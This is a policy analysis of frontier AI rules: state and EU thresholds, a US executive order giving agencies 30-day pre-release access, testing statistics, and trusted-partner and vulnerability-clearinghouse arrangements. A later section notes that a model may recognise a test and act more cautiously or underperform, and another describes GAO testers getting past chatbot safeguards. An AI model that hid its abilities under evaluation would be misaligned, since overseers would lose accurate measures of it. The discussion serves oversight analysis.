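Counting a developer's own fine-tuning is fairly simple, but it's harder to say what should happen when one company trains a model and another modifies it.

Under California and New York law, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model has not used that much, so on a natural reading it is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the same about companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

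A draft of the Illinois bill said that if an unaffiliated company modified a model, the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of the modified version, and the modifier would count if it met the definition itself. The enacted definitions omit that passage, so they don't settle whether the original developer has any duties for the modified version.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, with duties of its own, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, one indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk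 is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The two versions of the EU rule can set very different thresholds. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is 10^26, so a modifier would reach the threshold only with a training run about as large as the states' threshold. A modifier that didn't know the original figure would apply a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, 30 times lower. Yet even training that uses relatively little compute can change what a model can do, as De Mooy noted. The one-third figure is only indicative, so regulators could perhaps treat such a change as significant, but the modifier would have little warning.

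California's unsuccessful earlier bill, SB 1047, instead set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### What the tests measure well and badly

Developers can estimate compute before training, which is an advantage here as it was in Biden's 2023 order. Companies plan large training runs and reserve chips for them well in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act includes this point in a recital (an explanatory passage). A rule of thumb for estimating the compute a common type of language model needs is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the states' threshold. With 40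 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold.

The disadvantage is that compute measures what went into a model, and developers keep learning to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of hacking ability halves every year. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, one with equal hacking ability would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, half the states' threshold, and in five years it would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

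Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and reproduce much of its ability with far less computing. New York's original law tried to address this by including distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as an article on JD Supra explains, but the amended definition has no such provision. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses once it is running, including any repeated attempts at an attack.

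A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of those 200 would presumably not be at the frontier, so the state laws could apply to many unremarkable models while missing more dangerous ones trained with less compute. The Commission can revise the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the states have written theirs into statute.

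Revenue is easy to check and is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. In their findings in SB 53, California's legislators wrote of avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

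Revenue isn't a very good measure of resources. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend most of it on training and have almost nothing to sell. New York's original test would have covered that company, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the amendment narrowed the group by replacing this test with the revenue threshold. A company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 also won't become a large frontier developer until 2028.

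A capability test comes closest to the actual concern, because the danger to a hospital under attack depends on what the attacker's model can do, not on how much computing was used to train it. But testing can't begin until there is a model to test, and results from an unfinished version may not hold for the final one. A hacking test also misses other dangers, whereas a compute threshold covers any general model trained with enough computing, whatever it turns out to be good at.

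Letting an authority designate models can make up for some of these faults, because officials can respond to a dangerous model that no formula covers. But designation is less predictable than a formula. Freshfields notes that a developer can contest the Commission's designation, while the federal order provides no appeal.

Compute seems best suited to deciding which developers must prepare for scrutiny, and capability to deciding which models need it. The EU comes closest to combining the two, since its compute threshold creates a presumption that evidence about capability can overturn. This approach is weakest below the threshold of 10^25 operations, where the Commission has to notice a dangerous model before designating it.

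### Two invented models

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking and would meet the classified federal threshold. A large company with $20 billion in revenue uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train another, which writes and reasons well but is poor at hacking and would not meet the threshold. Both companies offer their models in all three states and in the EU.

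| Test | Start-up's model | Large company's model |
|---|---|---|
| State compute test: above 10^26 operations | No, at half the threshold | Yes, at three times the threshold |
| State revenue test: frontier developer with over $500 million | No | Yes |
| EU presumption: above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, at five times the threshold | Yes, at 30 times the threshold |
| EU designation by the Commission | Not needed | Not needed |
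| Federal cyber-capability test | Yes | No |

The start-up has no duties under the three state laws, although its model is a covered frontier model under the federal order and the one that federal officials would want to examine before release. The large company has all the state duties, but the order doesn't cover its model. This difference may be justified, because the state laws also address biological weapons and loss of control, risks that the large model could pose.

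EU law covers both models, at least at first. The large company could try to rebut the presumption, but showing only that its model is weak at hacking would probably not be enough if the model were among the most advanced in other respects. If the start-up had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply, and the law would cover the model only if the Commission designated it.

If the start-up used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and it would become a frontier developer in all three states, though not a large one. If the large company fine-tuned its model on hacking tasks until it passed the federal threshold, its federal status might change but its state status would not.

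A developer that calls its model "covered", or says that it isn't, has therefore said little until it names the law.

California has a procedure that could bring the definitions closer together. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether California should update its definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. An executive order may not count as either, and the department can't copy a threshold that the federal government has not published. The recommendations would not change the law by themselves, so any new threshold would need another statute. An earlier version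 of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

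## What does a developer give the government, and what can be learned in 30 days?

Two short clauses in section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 set out how a developer asks for a decision on its model and gives the government access. They don't specify what form the access takes or provide for a report to the developer at the end.

### Asking and agreeing terms

In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). When officials presented the framework in early August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have essentially been relying on memory.

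The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the government's answer. This makes a launch hard to plan, because the developer may need to set aside a month if the answer is "yes."

Labeling a model a covered frontier model does not oblige its developer to give the government anything. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted by Breaking Defense (2026)).

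The order's protections begin only once a model is covered, so a careful developer would want signed terms before the first test. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, a client briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, advise developers to insist on legal and technical assurances before they make a model available. Companies that already have testing agreements with CAISI may have suitable terms, but those agreements are with the Commerce Department and don't necessarily bind the NSA.

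### A worked calendar

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Suppose a developer wants to release a covered model to the public on 1 March 2027, after two weeks of access for trusted partners only, and officials take two weeks to decide whether the model is covered.

| Date | Event | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|
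| 2 January | Developer asks whether the model is covered | 58 |
| 16 January | Government's access begins | 44 |
| 15 February | Trusted partners receive the model | 14 |
| 1 March | Public release | 0 |

A developer that mistakenly counted back from the public release would open access on 30 January, and the government would have only 16 days with the model before the partners received it.

If the 30 days are calendar days, as Sacks reads them, even the full window has only 19 working days, because it includes five weekends and a federal holiday. Automated tests can run over a weekend, but people have to set them up and read the results.

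The two weeks for the government's decision are a guess. If officials took three weeks, they would answer on 23 January, and the developer would have to either give the government 23 days or delay the partner release by a week. The order allows both options, since the period is "up to" 30 days and the developer sets the release date.

The developer also has little time to fix problems. If officials reported a serious problem on 10 February, the developer would have five days to fix it before partners received the model and 19 days before the public did. The developer might let partners start with the flawed version, which would be more acceptable with a few experienced security teams than with two hundred companies.

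The timing is less clear for a developer that plans no partner phase. With no partner date to count back from, the public release date would presumably be used instead. The order also doesn't define "release", so it's uncertain whether letting outside specialists test a model early, as developers often do, would count as releasing it to a partner. Conner says the unpublished framework leaves open the related question of whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

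### What "access" could mean

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that this could mean using a model through a service its developer controls, running a version inside a government system, or receiving access for security testing. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

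The table lists six forms of access. "Documented" means there is public evidence that developers have given government bodies that form of access, whether or not they did so under the framework.

| Form of access | What testers can learn | Main risk to the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model responds to a customer | Leaks about an unannounced product | Documented |
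| Queries with safeguards reduced or off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Leaks of dangerous output | Documented by CAISI |
| Visible reasoning | Why an attempt failed, and sometimes whether the model recognised a test | Rivals could train imitations on leaked text | Conjecture |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after a little more training | Testers create a more dangerous version | Conjecture |
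| Model weights | All of the above, plus the model's internal workings | Theft of the whole model | Conjecture, with some hints |
| Internal documents | How the developer built and tested the model | Exposure of trade secrets | Documented only as a briefing |

Ordinary queries are the easiest kind of access to arrange, but when the model refuses, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. Switching off the safeguards helps, but there can be more than one kind. Developers often use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and they can switch these off in moments. They also train the model itself to refuse some requests, and removing those refusals usually takes a different version of the model. Testers who only have the classifiers switched off may still underestimate what a determined attacker could get.

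Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of them. The full text can help testers tell whether a model failed because it lacks a skill or because a tool broke, but the written steps don't always reflect what produced the answer.

Fine-tuning goes further by letting testers change the model. If a small amount of training on hacking exercises greatly improves its score, the model was probably close to having the ability already, and a thief or a determined customer might be able to bring that ability out. The developer can offer fine-tuning on its own computers without handing over the weights.

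With the weights, testers could do all of this without the developer watching. They could also examine the numerical activity inside the model as it runs, which may reveal things its answers do not. But they would need enough specialised chips to run the model, and if the weights leaked, the company could lose its most valuable asset.

Wilson Sonsini expects the government to receive a "pre-release copy" of the model during the access window. This is the firm's interpretation, since the order says only "access". Axios's account of the framework gives it some support. Its sources said that models "would be stored in high-security environments", which suggests a copy on government systems, unless the sources were speaking loosely.

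The NSA also has a practical reason to want a copy of the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can normally see what testers send to it, so it could learn the tasks in the NSA's classified benchmark. Installing the model on a classified government network would keep the tasks secret from the developer, but would put the weights, or at least an encrypted copy of them, outside the company's premises. Developer staff with security clearances could run the model there, which would protect both sides better than simply handing it over. No public account shows which of these arrangements the agencies have chosen.

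A developer's documents could save testers a good deal of time, since the developer will already have run many tests. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming. OpenAI has said publicly that it previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The quoted statement doesn't cover how much testing officials did themselves.

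To assess a model's hacking ability, the government probably needs at least to query it with both kinds of safeguard removed and see enough of its reasoning text to explain failures. Fine-tuning is most useful when a model does unexpectedly badly, because it can show whether the poor score reflects the model's real ability. The argument for handing over weights depends more on keeping the government's tests secret than on what the weights reveal, and the agencies may be able to keep the tests secret in other ways.

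### Protecting the developer's secrets

The order makes access subject to several kinds of "appropriate" requirements. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms would limit who may learn about the model and whom they may tell. Cybersecurity measures are meant to keep outsiders from stealing it, and insider-risk measures to keep employees or contractors from leaking it. Intellectual-property protection could prevent an agency from passing the design to a rival or using the model's output to train another system.

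The order also lists "use", which may matter because the NSA is both a tester and a potential customer. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, partly to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. A developer might therefore want written terms on whether the agency may use a model for operations during the access window or only test it. It might also want to settle what happens to any software flaws the model finds.

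The framework is supposed to spell out all these protections, according to Axios. People briefed on it said that it limits which employees can use a model and requires detailed logs of who does. Logs may discourage leaks and help investigators trace them, but they can't undo a leak. The same people said that officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, and every additional office makes it harder to limit access. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

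The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer would have to rely on a signed agreement or existing law if an agency broke these terms.

Existing law gives fairly good protection to information that a company hands over. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

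Protection is less certain for information that the government produces about a model. The exemption covers commercial information "obtained from a person", and a score that officials calculate may not qualify unless it reveals something the developer supplied. The NSA's scores are presumably classified, which would keep them from the public on other grounds, but an unclassified CAISI score would be more open to disclosure. The agency probably has no record of the model's weights to release if officials only send queries to the developer's servers, because it never obtains the weights.

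Trade-secret law also expects owners to take reasonable steps to keep their secrets. Sharing a model with an agency that has promised confidentiality should meet that requirement, but sharing it before any agreement is signed is riskier. This is another reason to settle terms before officials test whether a model is covered.

### What the developer gets back

The agencies need to share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the access clause, section 3(b)(ii), doesn't mention a report, a pass mark or a duty to fix anything. A developer could therefore give the government a model for 30 days and never be told what the agencies found.

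That would waste much of the value of the exercise, since it is the developer who can fix the model. Officials could describe the type of weakness, say how confident they are and let the developer's engineers reproduce the problem with a different example, all without revealing the classified tasks.

Customers and outside researchers are likely to learn less. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter in response to the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by La Nación (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

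### The agreements behind the framework

The framework builds on CAISI's existing testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the two companies renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan at about the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

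Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking, while the order's designation depends on hacking alone. The 2024 agreements also included access after release, which lets testers return to a model once the developer has changed it. The order provides only for the period before partners receive the model. The Congressional Research Service points out that neither of the 2024 agreements required the results to be public.

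The order came after the May agreements and doesn't say how the two arrangements fit together. A developer might face separate tests by CAISI and the NSA, or a single joint review. A joint review would save time, but CAISI's staff would need suitable clearances to work with the classified benchmark.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), so it has real experience. If it did them all after the first agreements in 2024, it averaged roughly two a month. However, the total includes models that were already public, and it doesn't show how long each evaluation took or what kind of access the testers had. An afternoon of standard questions could count the same as a month of attempted network attacks.

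### What a short test can establish

A short test can show that a problem exists. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two services to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted in some way, including through refusals and account suspensions. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

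The study tested released products with their safeguards on, so it measured how well the safeguards held up rather than the most the models could do. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the services. The basic finding still holds, because one success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard.

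Showing that a model can't do something takes much more work than showing that it can. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. After 300 attempts with no success, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Even a 1% rate may not be very reassuring, since an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

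Comparing two versions of a model also takes many runs. UK AISI ran each of the two Mythos versions ten times and observed success rates of 30% and 60%, but that was too few runs to establish that the versions differed. If those were the true rates, testers would need about 42 runs of each version, or 84 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

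Whether that fits into 30 days depends on computing power. If each run takes a full day, a team that could manage four runs at once would need 21 days, leaving little time for anything else. With enough computing power for 40 at once, it would need three days. For this kind of question, more chips could help as much as a longer window.

### Who would do the testing?

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies can bring to rigorous testing. The Associated Press reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That averages about $820,000 every 30 days for all the centre's work. If two developers submitted models at once, each would get at most half of that amount.

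The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Its director was dismissed in April within days of starting. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear this arrangement could lead officials to alter or soften findings, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

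The NSA has far more resources than CAISI, and they may matter more because the NSA's director decides which models are covered. But there is no public information on how many of its people can evaluate AI models or how much computing power it has set aside for the work. Being very good at breaking into networks also doesn't mean an agency knows how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model.

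The Federation of American Scientists proposed outside assessors in October, naming federally funded research centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, as well as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services.

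The proposal would help most with the shortage of people. It would work within 30 days only if the centres had contracts, clearances and computers ready before a model arrived, since arranging these could easily take longer than the window itself. It would also give more people access to a developer's secrets. (The federation makes a separate proposal, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.)

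### Hidden ability and later changes

A larger staff would not solve every problem. Testers usually improve their tools and instructions as they learn where the model gets stuck, and each improvement may mean running the test again. A month allows several rounds, but once the model is on sale, thousands of users will be looking for ways past the same obstacles with no deadline. A test before release is therefore more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it.

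Another difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is in a test. A simulated company network might have no ordinary employees using it and a suspiciously convenient target, and a model trained on descriptions of such exercises could notice these signs. It might then behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or perform worse than it could. Running the test more often won't fix this, because every run has the same flaw. More realistic test networks would help. Access to the model's reasoning would too, because the reasoning sometimes mentions the test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

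The model may also change after testing. Submitting a version close to launch, as officials have encouraged, reduces the gap between what the government tests and what customers receive. But it leaves the developer less time to fix anything the testers find, and a major fix produces a version nobody has tested. The order doesn't provide for retesting. If Mythos did improve between UK AISI's two tests, the change took about a month, roughly the length of one access window.

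As a simple precaution, the agency could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the released weights. The comparison would reveal any change to the weights, including harmless ones. It would miss new tools, weaker classifiers and other changes to the product around the model, so the developer would have to report those separately.

Showing officials a version several months before launch would also give a developer time to change its plans and testers time to prepare better tests for the final version. Two shorter examinations, one during development and one just before release, might be more useful than a single 30-day one. The order would allow this, because it lets developers approach the government about models under development and sets no minimum length for access.

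A window just before release also comes too late for harm that a model does during development, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents involving unreleased models, according to Axios, and the state laws do not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

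## Who may use the model before the public?

After the government's access window, a covered frontier model may go to a small group of trusted partners before its general release. Section 3(b)(iii) of Executive Order 14409 has developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" these partners, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The section sets no selection criteria, maximum number of partners or minimum length for the partner phase, and it doesn't specify what happens if the two sides disagree. The developer might propose a list and hear the government's comments, each side might have a veto, or officials might in effect choose the partners themselves, although "collaborate" suggests a more equal role for the developer.

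Section 2(c)(iii) covers defenders who would be unlikely to make a short list. It directs CISA to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for public bodies at every level of government and for operators of essential services, including rural hospitals, small banks and utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but this access need not come before public release. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not to AI developers, so CISA can't use them to make a developer supply a hospital or lower its price. The order also directs the White House budget office to look for grant money, but only for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

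The order's provisions on access and patching are easy to confuse with each other and with the company programmes that came before them:

| Arrangement | What participants get | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) and Daybreak (OpenAI) | Early use of the company's cyber-capable models | The company, at least until June 2026 |
| Trusted partners, section 3(b)(iii) | Use of a covered model after the government and before the public | The developer and the government together |
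| Help for defenders, section 2(c)(iii) | Help obtaining security tools, possibly including covered models | Not specified |
| Clearinghouse, section 2(d) | Coordination of flaw reports and fixes | Participants volunteer, and the government has published no selection rules |

### The value of a head start

If a program's maintainers get the model first, they can write and distribute a fix before attackers have a comparable tool. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites the security firm Mandiant's March finding that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

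The benefit depends on who gets the head start. Suppose the partner phase lasts 14 days, and the maker of a hospital records system finds a flaw on day 2 and releases a fix on day 12. A hospital that installs the fix within two days is protected against that flaw when the public gets the model. A hospital that updates its software once a month could remain exposed for several weeks, and the fix may increase its risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

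If a hospital had the model and its software's maker did not, the hospital might find a flaw but usually couldn't rewrite the program. It would have to report the flaw and wait for a fix, perhaps with the system disconnected. This is a reason to give the earliest access to the people who maintain widely used software. A rural hospital may gain more from a prompt fix and clear instructions than from a model that nobody on its staff has time to run. The main exception is custom equipment, such as a water plant's control systems, which the maker may no longer support and only the operator can test.

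Each extra partner also adds some risk. For example, if each partner independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use the model during the preview, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. Such a leak would be less serious than losing the weights, because a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can cut off a stolen account. The risk is still a reasonable argument for a short list of organisations that guard their systems well.

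### From company lists to government approval

Developers originally chose their early users themselves. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up Daybreak for its own cybersecurity model. Both often included major enterprise customers, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Large companies are sensible partners because they run important systems and employ skilled security teams, but they are also the customers developers most want to please, which biases the developers' choices.

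The government became involved in June, when OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's public statement said only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, as quoted by Combs (2026) in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

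On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that the companies alone decide their "timing and scope".

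The official seems to have been denying the substance of CNBC's report, since the scope of a release would ordinarily include who receives the model. That makes it harder to reconcile the accounts by supposing that the government approves partners but not releases. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and part of what they described had yet to happen. Altman's memo makes their account more believable, at least for June, when the framework did not exist and both sides were improvising.

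CNBC also cited a person who said that the new vulnerability clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving access. This is harder to reconcile with the order, which places the clearinghouse in section 2 and partner selection in section 3. The White House's launch statement (2026) describes coordinating the repair of software flaws and does not mention deciding who may use new models. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, concludes that the clearinghouse leaves the section 3 process unchanged. However, the same agencies have roles in both the clearinghouse and partner selection, so the officials who run the clearinghouse may also influence which partners are chosen.

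### Who is on the list?

By September, companies badly wanted to be trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The word "membership" suggests a standing list whose members receive each new model, but the order would also allow a fresh selection for each model. A standing list would save time, but an organisation wrongly left off would miss every model until someone corrected the mistake.

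Some details of earlier lists are public. Quartz (2026) reports that roughly 100 approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions in late June. All were large American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a statement quoted in O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But thousands of businesses could be called infrastructure providers, and it isn't clear from that description how officials chose about 100.

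The White House does not appear to have published selection criteria or a list of partners since then. In August it would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy's lawsuit may reveal more, because the group has asked for the access criteria.

There is a decent security argument for not naming the organisations that have the model, since an attacker with the list would know whose passwords to steal. The argument for keeping the selection criteria secret is much weaker. A utility that could read them would know whether to apply and what to improve if officials turned it down.

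### The vulnerability clearinghouse

If many partners scan the same program, its maintainers may receive the same report dozens of times, along with reports of flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse is meant to deal with these duplicate and false reports. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, though it was already operating by then. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

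Someone who finds a flaw can send a report to Gold Eagle, where software helps check whether the flaw is real and whether someone else has already reported it. Reports that meet the requirements open a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinated disclosure, where the finder and the software's maker work on a fix before the details become public. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the new system supplements private reporting channels. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent. Officials also plan to use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws themselves.

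Taking part in Gold Eagle therefore isn't the same as being a trusted partner. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, takes part and passes relevant findings to its members, who can also apply to join directly (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). A small utility could benefit from these findings without using the model.

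Many security specialists doubt that the clearinghouse can handle the work. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE cannot afford enough analysts. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review, which could easily use up the whole head start. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. She thinks the government's most realistic gain would be to stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like.

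The Treasury's leading role is also contentious. The choice may reflect the fact that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But software maintainers have worked for years with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team, not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, would prefer to restaff CISA and leave the rest to industry, which has already started several coordination projects. One of them, Athena, includes members of Glasswing and Daybreak, according to a separate Cybersecurity Dive article. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard launched Athena, was more positive about the government's role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

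Gold Eagle also depends on companies being willing to report what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability for sharing such information, but Congress had authorised those protections only until 30 September 2026. A senior official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed.

### Has early access led to fixes?

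The evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws is stronger than the evidence that it gets those flaws fixed. Mythos alone found thousands of flaws. Security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from false reports as they gained experience with Mythos and similar models. The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls Glasswing a success and argues that giving models directly to defenders works better than a state-run clearinghouse.

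Counting the flaws that partners discover can overstate the benefit of early access. Suppose partners find 1,000 real flaws before release and the software's makers fix 600 of them in time. If every flaw affects the same number of computers, and half of the affected computers install each fix, early access has removed only 30% of the exposure to those flaws. Software companies might have made some of those fixes without the model, since they were finding and repairing flaws long before Mythos.

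Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now so that outsiders can later judge whether the clearinghouse helped. A fairly simple measure would be to take the flaws that outsiders find using a model after its public release and count how many the partners had already fixed. The White House's launch statement gives no such figures. It reports that Gold Eagle has begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, which are the steps before a repair.

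### Who gains and who is left out?

Early access can have commercial as well as security benefits. If two companies sell security software and only one is a trusted partner, the partner can build the new model into its product and have it ready on release day. The order's aim of promoting "secure innovation" is broad enough to allow this. Developers could reduce the advantage by limiting partners to defensive work during the preview, but the partner's staff would still have several weeks more experience with the model.

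Large companies would probably do well even under fair criteria, because they maintain more of the software that everyone uses and can afford better security. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether these companies were chosen on merit or favoured. A company with a government contract or a friend in the administration might receive access on merit and still appear to have got it through political influence. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Combs that a few people could end up controlling a powerful technology without transparency or accountability. Leaving the choice to developers would reduce the risk of political favouritism, but it would bring back their incentive to favour big customers.

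Two groups of open-source developers have different complaints. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that the framework does not cover developers who publish model weights, and some of them fear losing customers as a result. Developers who maintain open-source software need access to other people's models to check their own code. Some take part in Gold Eagle, but they may receive only reports of flaws. Volunteers maintain many packages that large companies depend on, so leaving them off the partner list would weaken the companies' defences too.

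The same is true of foreign companies. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models shut out defenders in allied countries and foreign employees of American firms, according to Chatham House. Keeping a model from foreigners may lower the risk of espionage, but American hospitals and banks also run software written abroad. If the companies that write this software can't use the model before its public release, they will be looking for flaws at the same time as attackers.

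A partner phase also helps only while attackers lack a similar tool. CNBC reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, announced in July, had largely caught up with the leading American models in overall performance. It may be weaker at hacking. But if open models nearly match a covered model's hacking ability, restricting the covered model will do little to slow attackers and will mostly delay defenders who are not on the list.

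## Is participation voluntary in practice?

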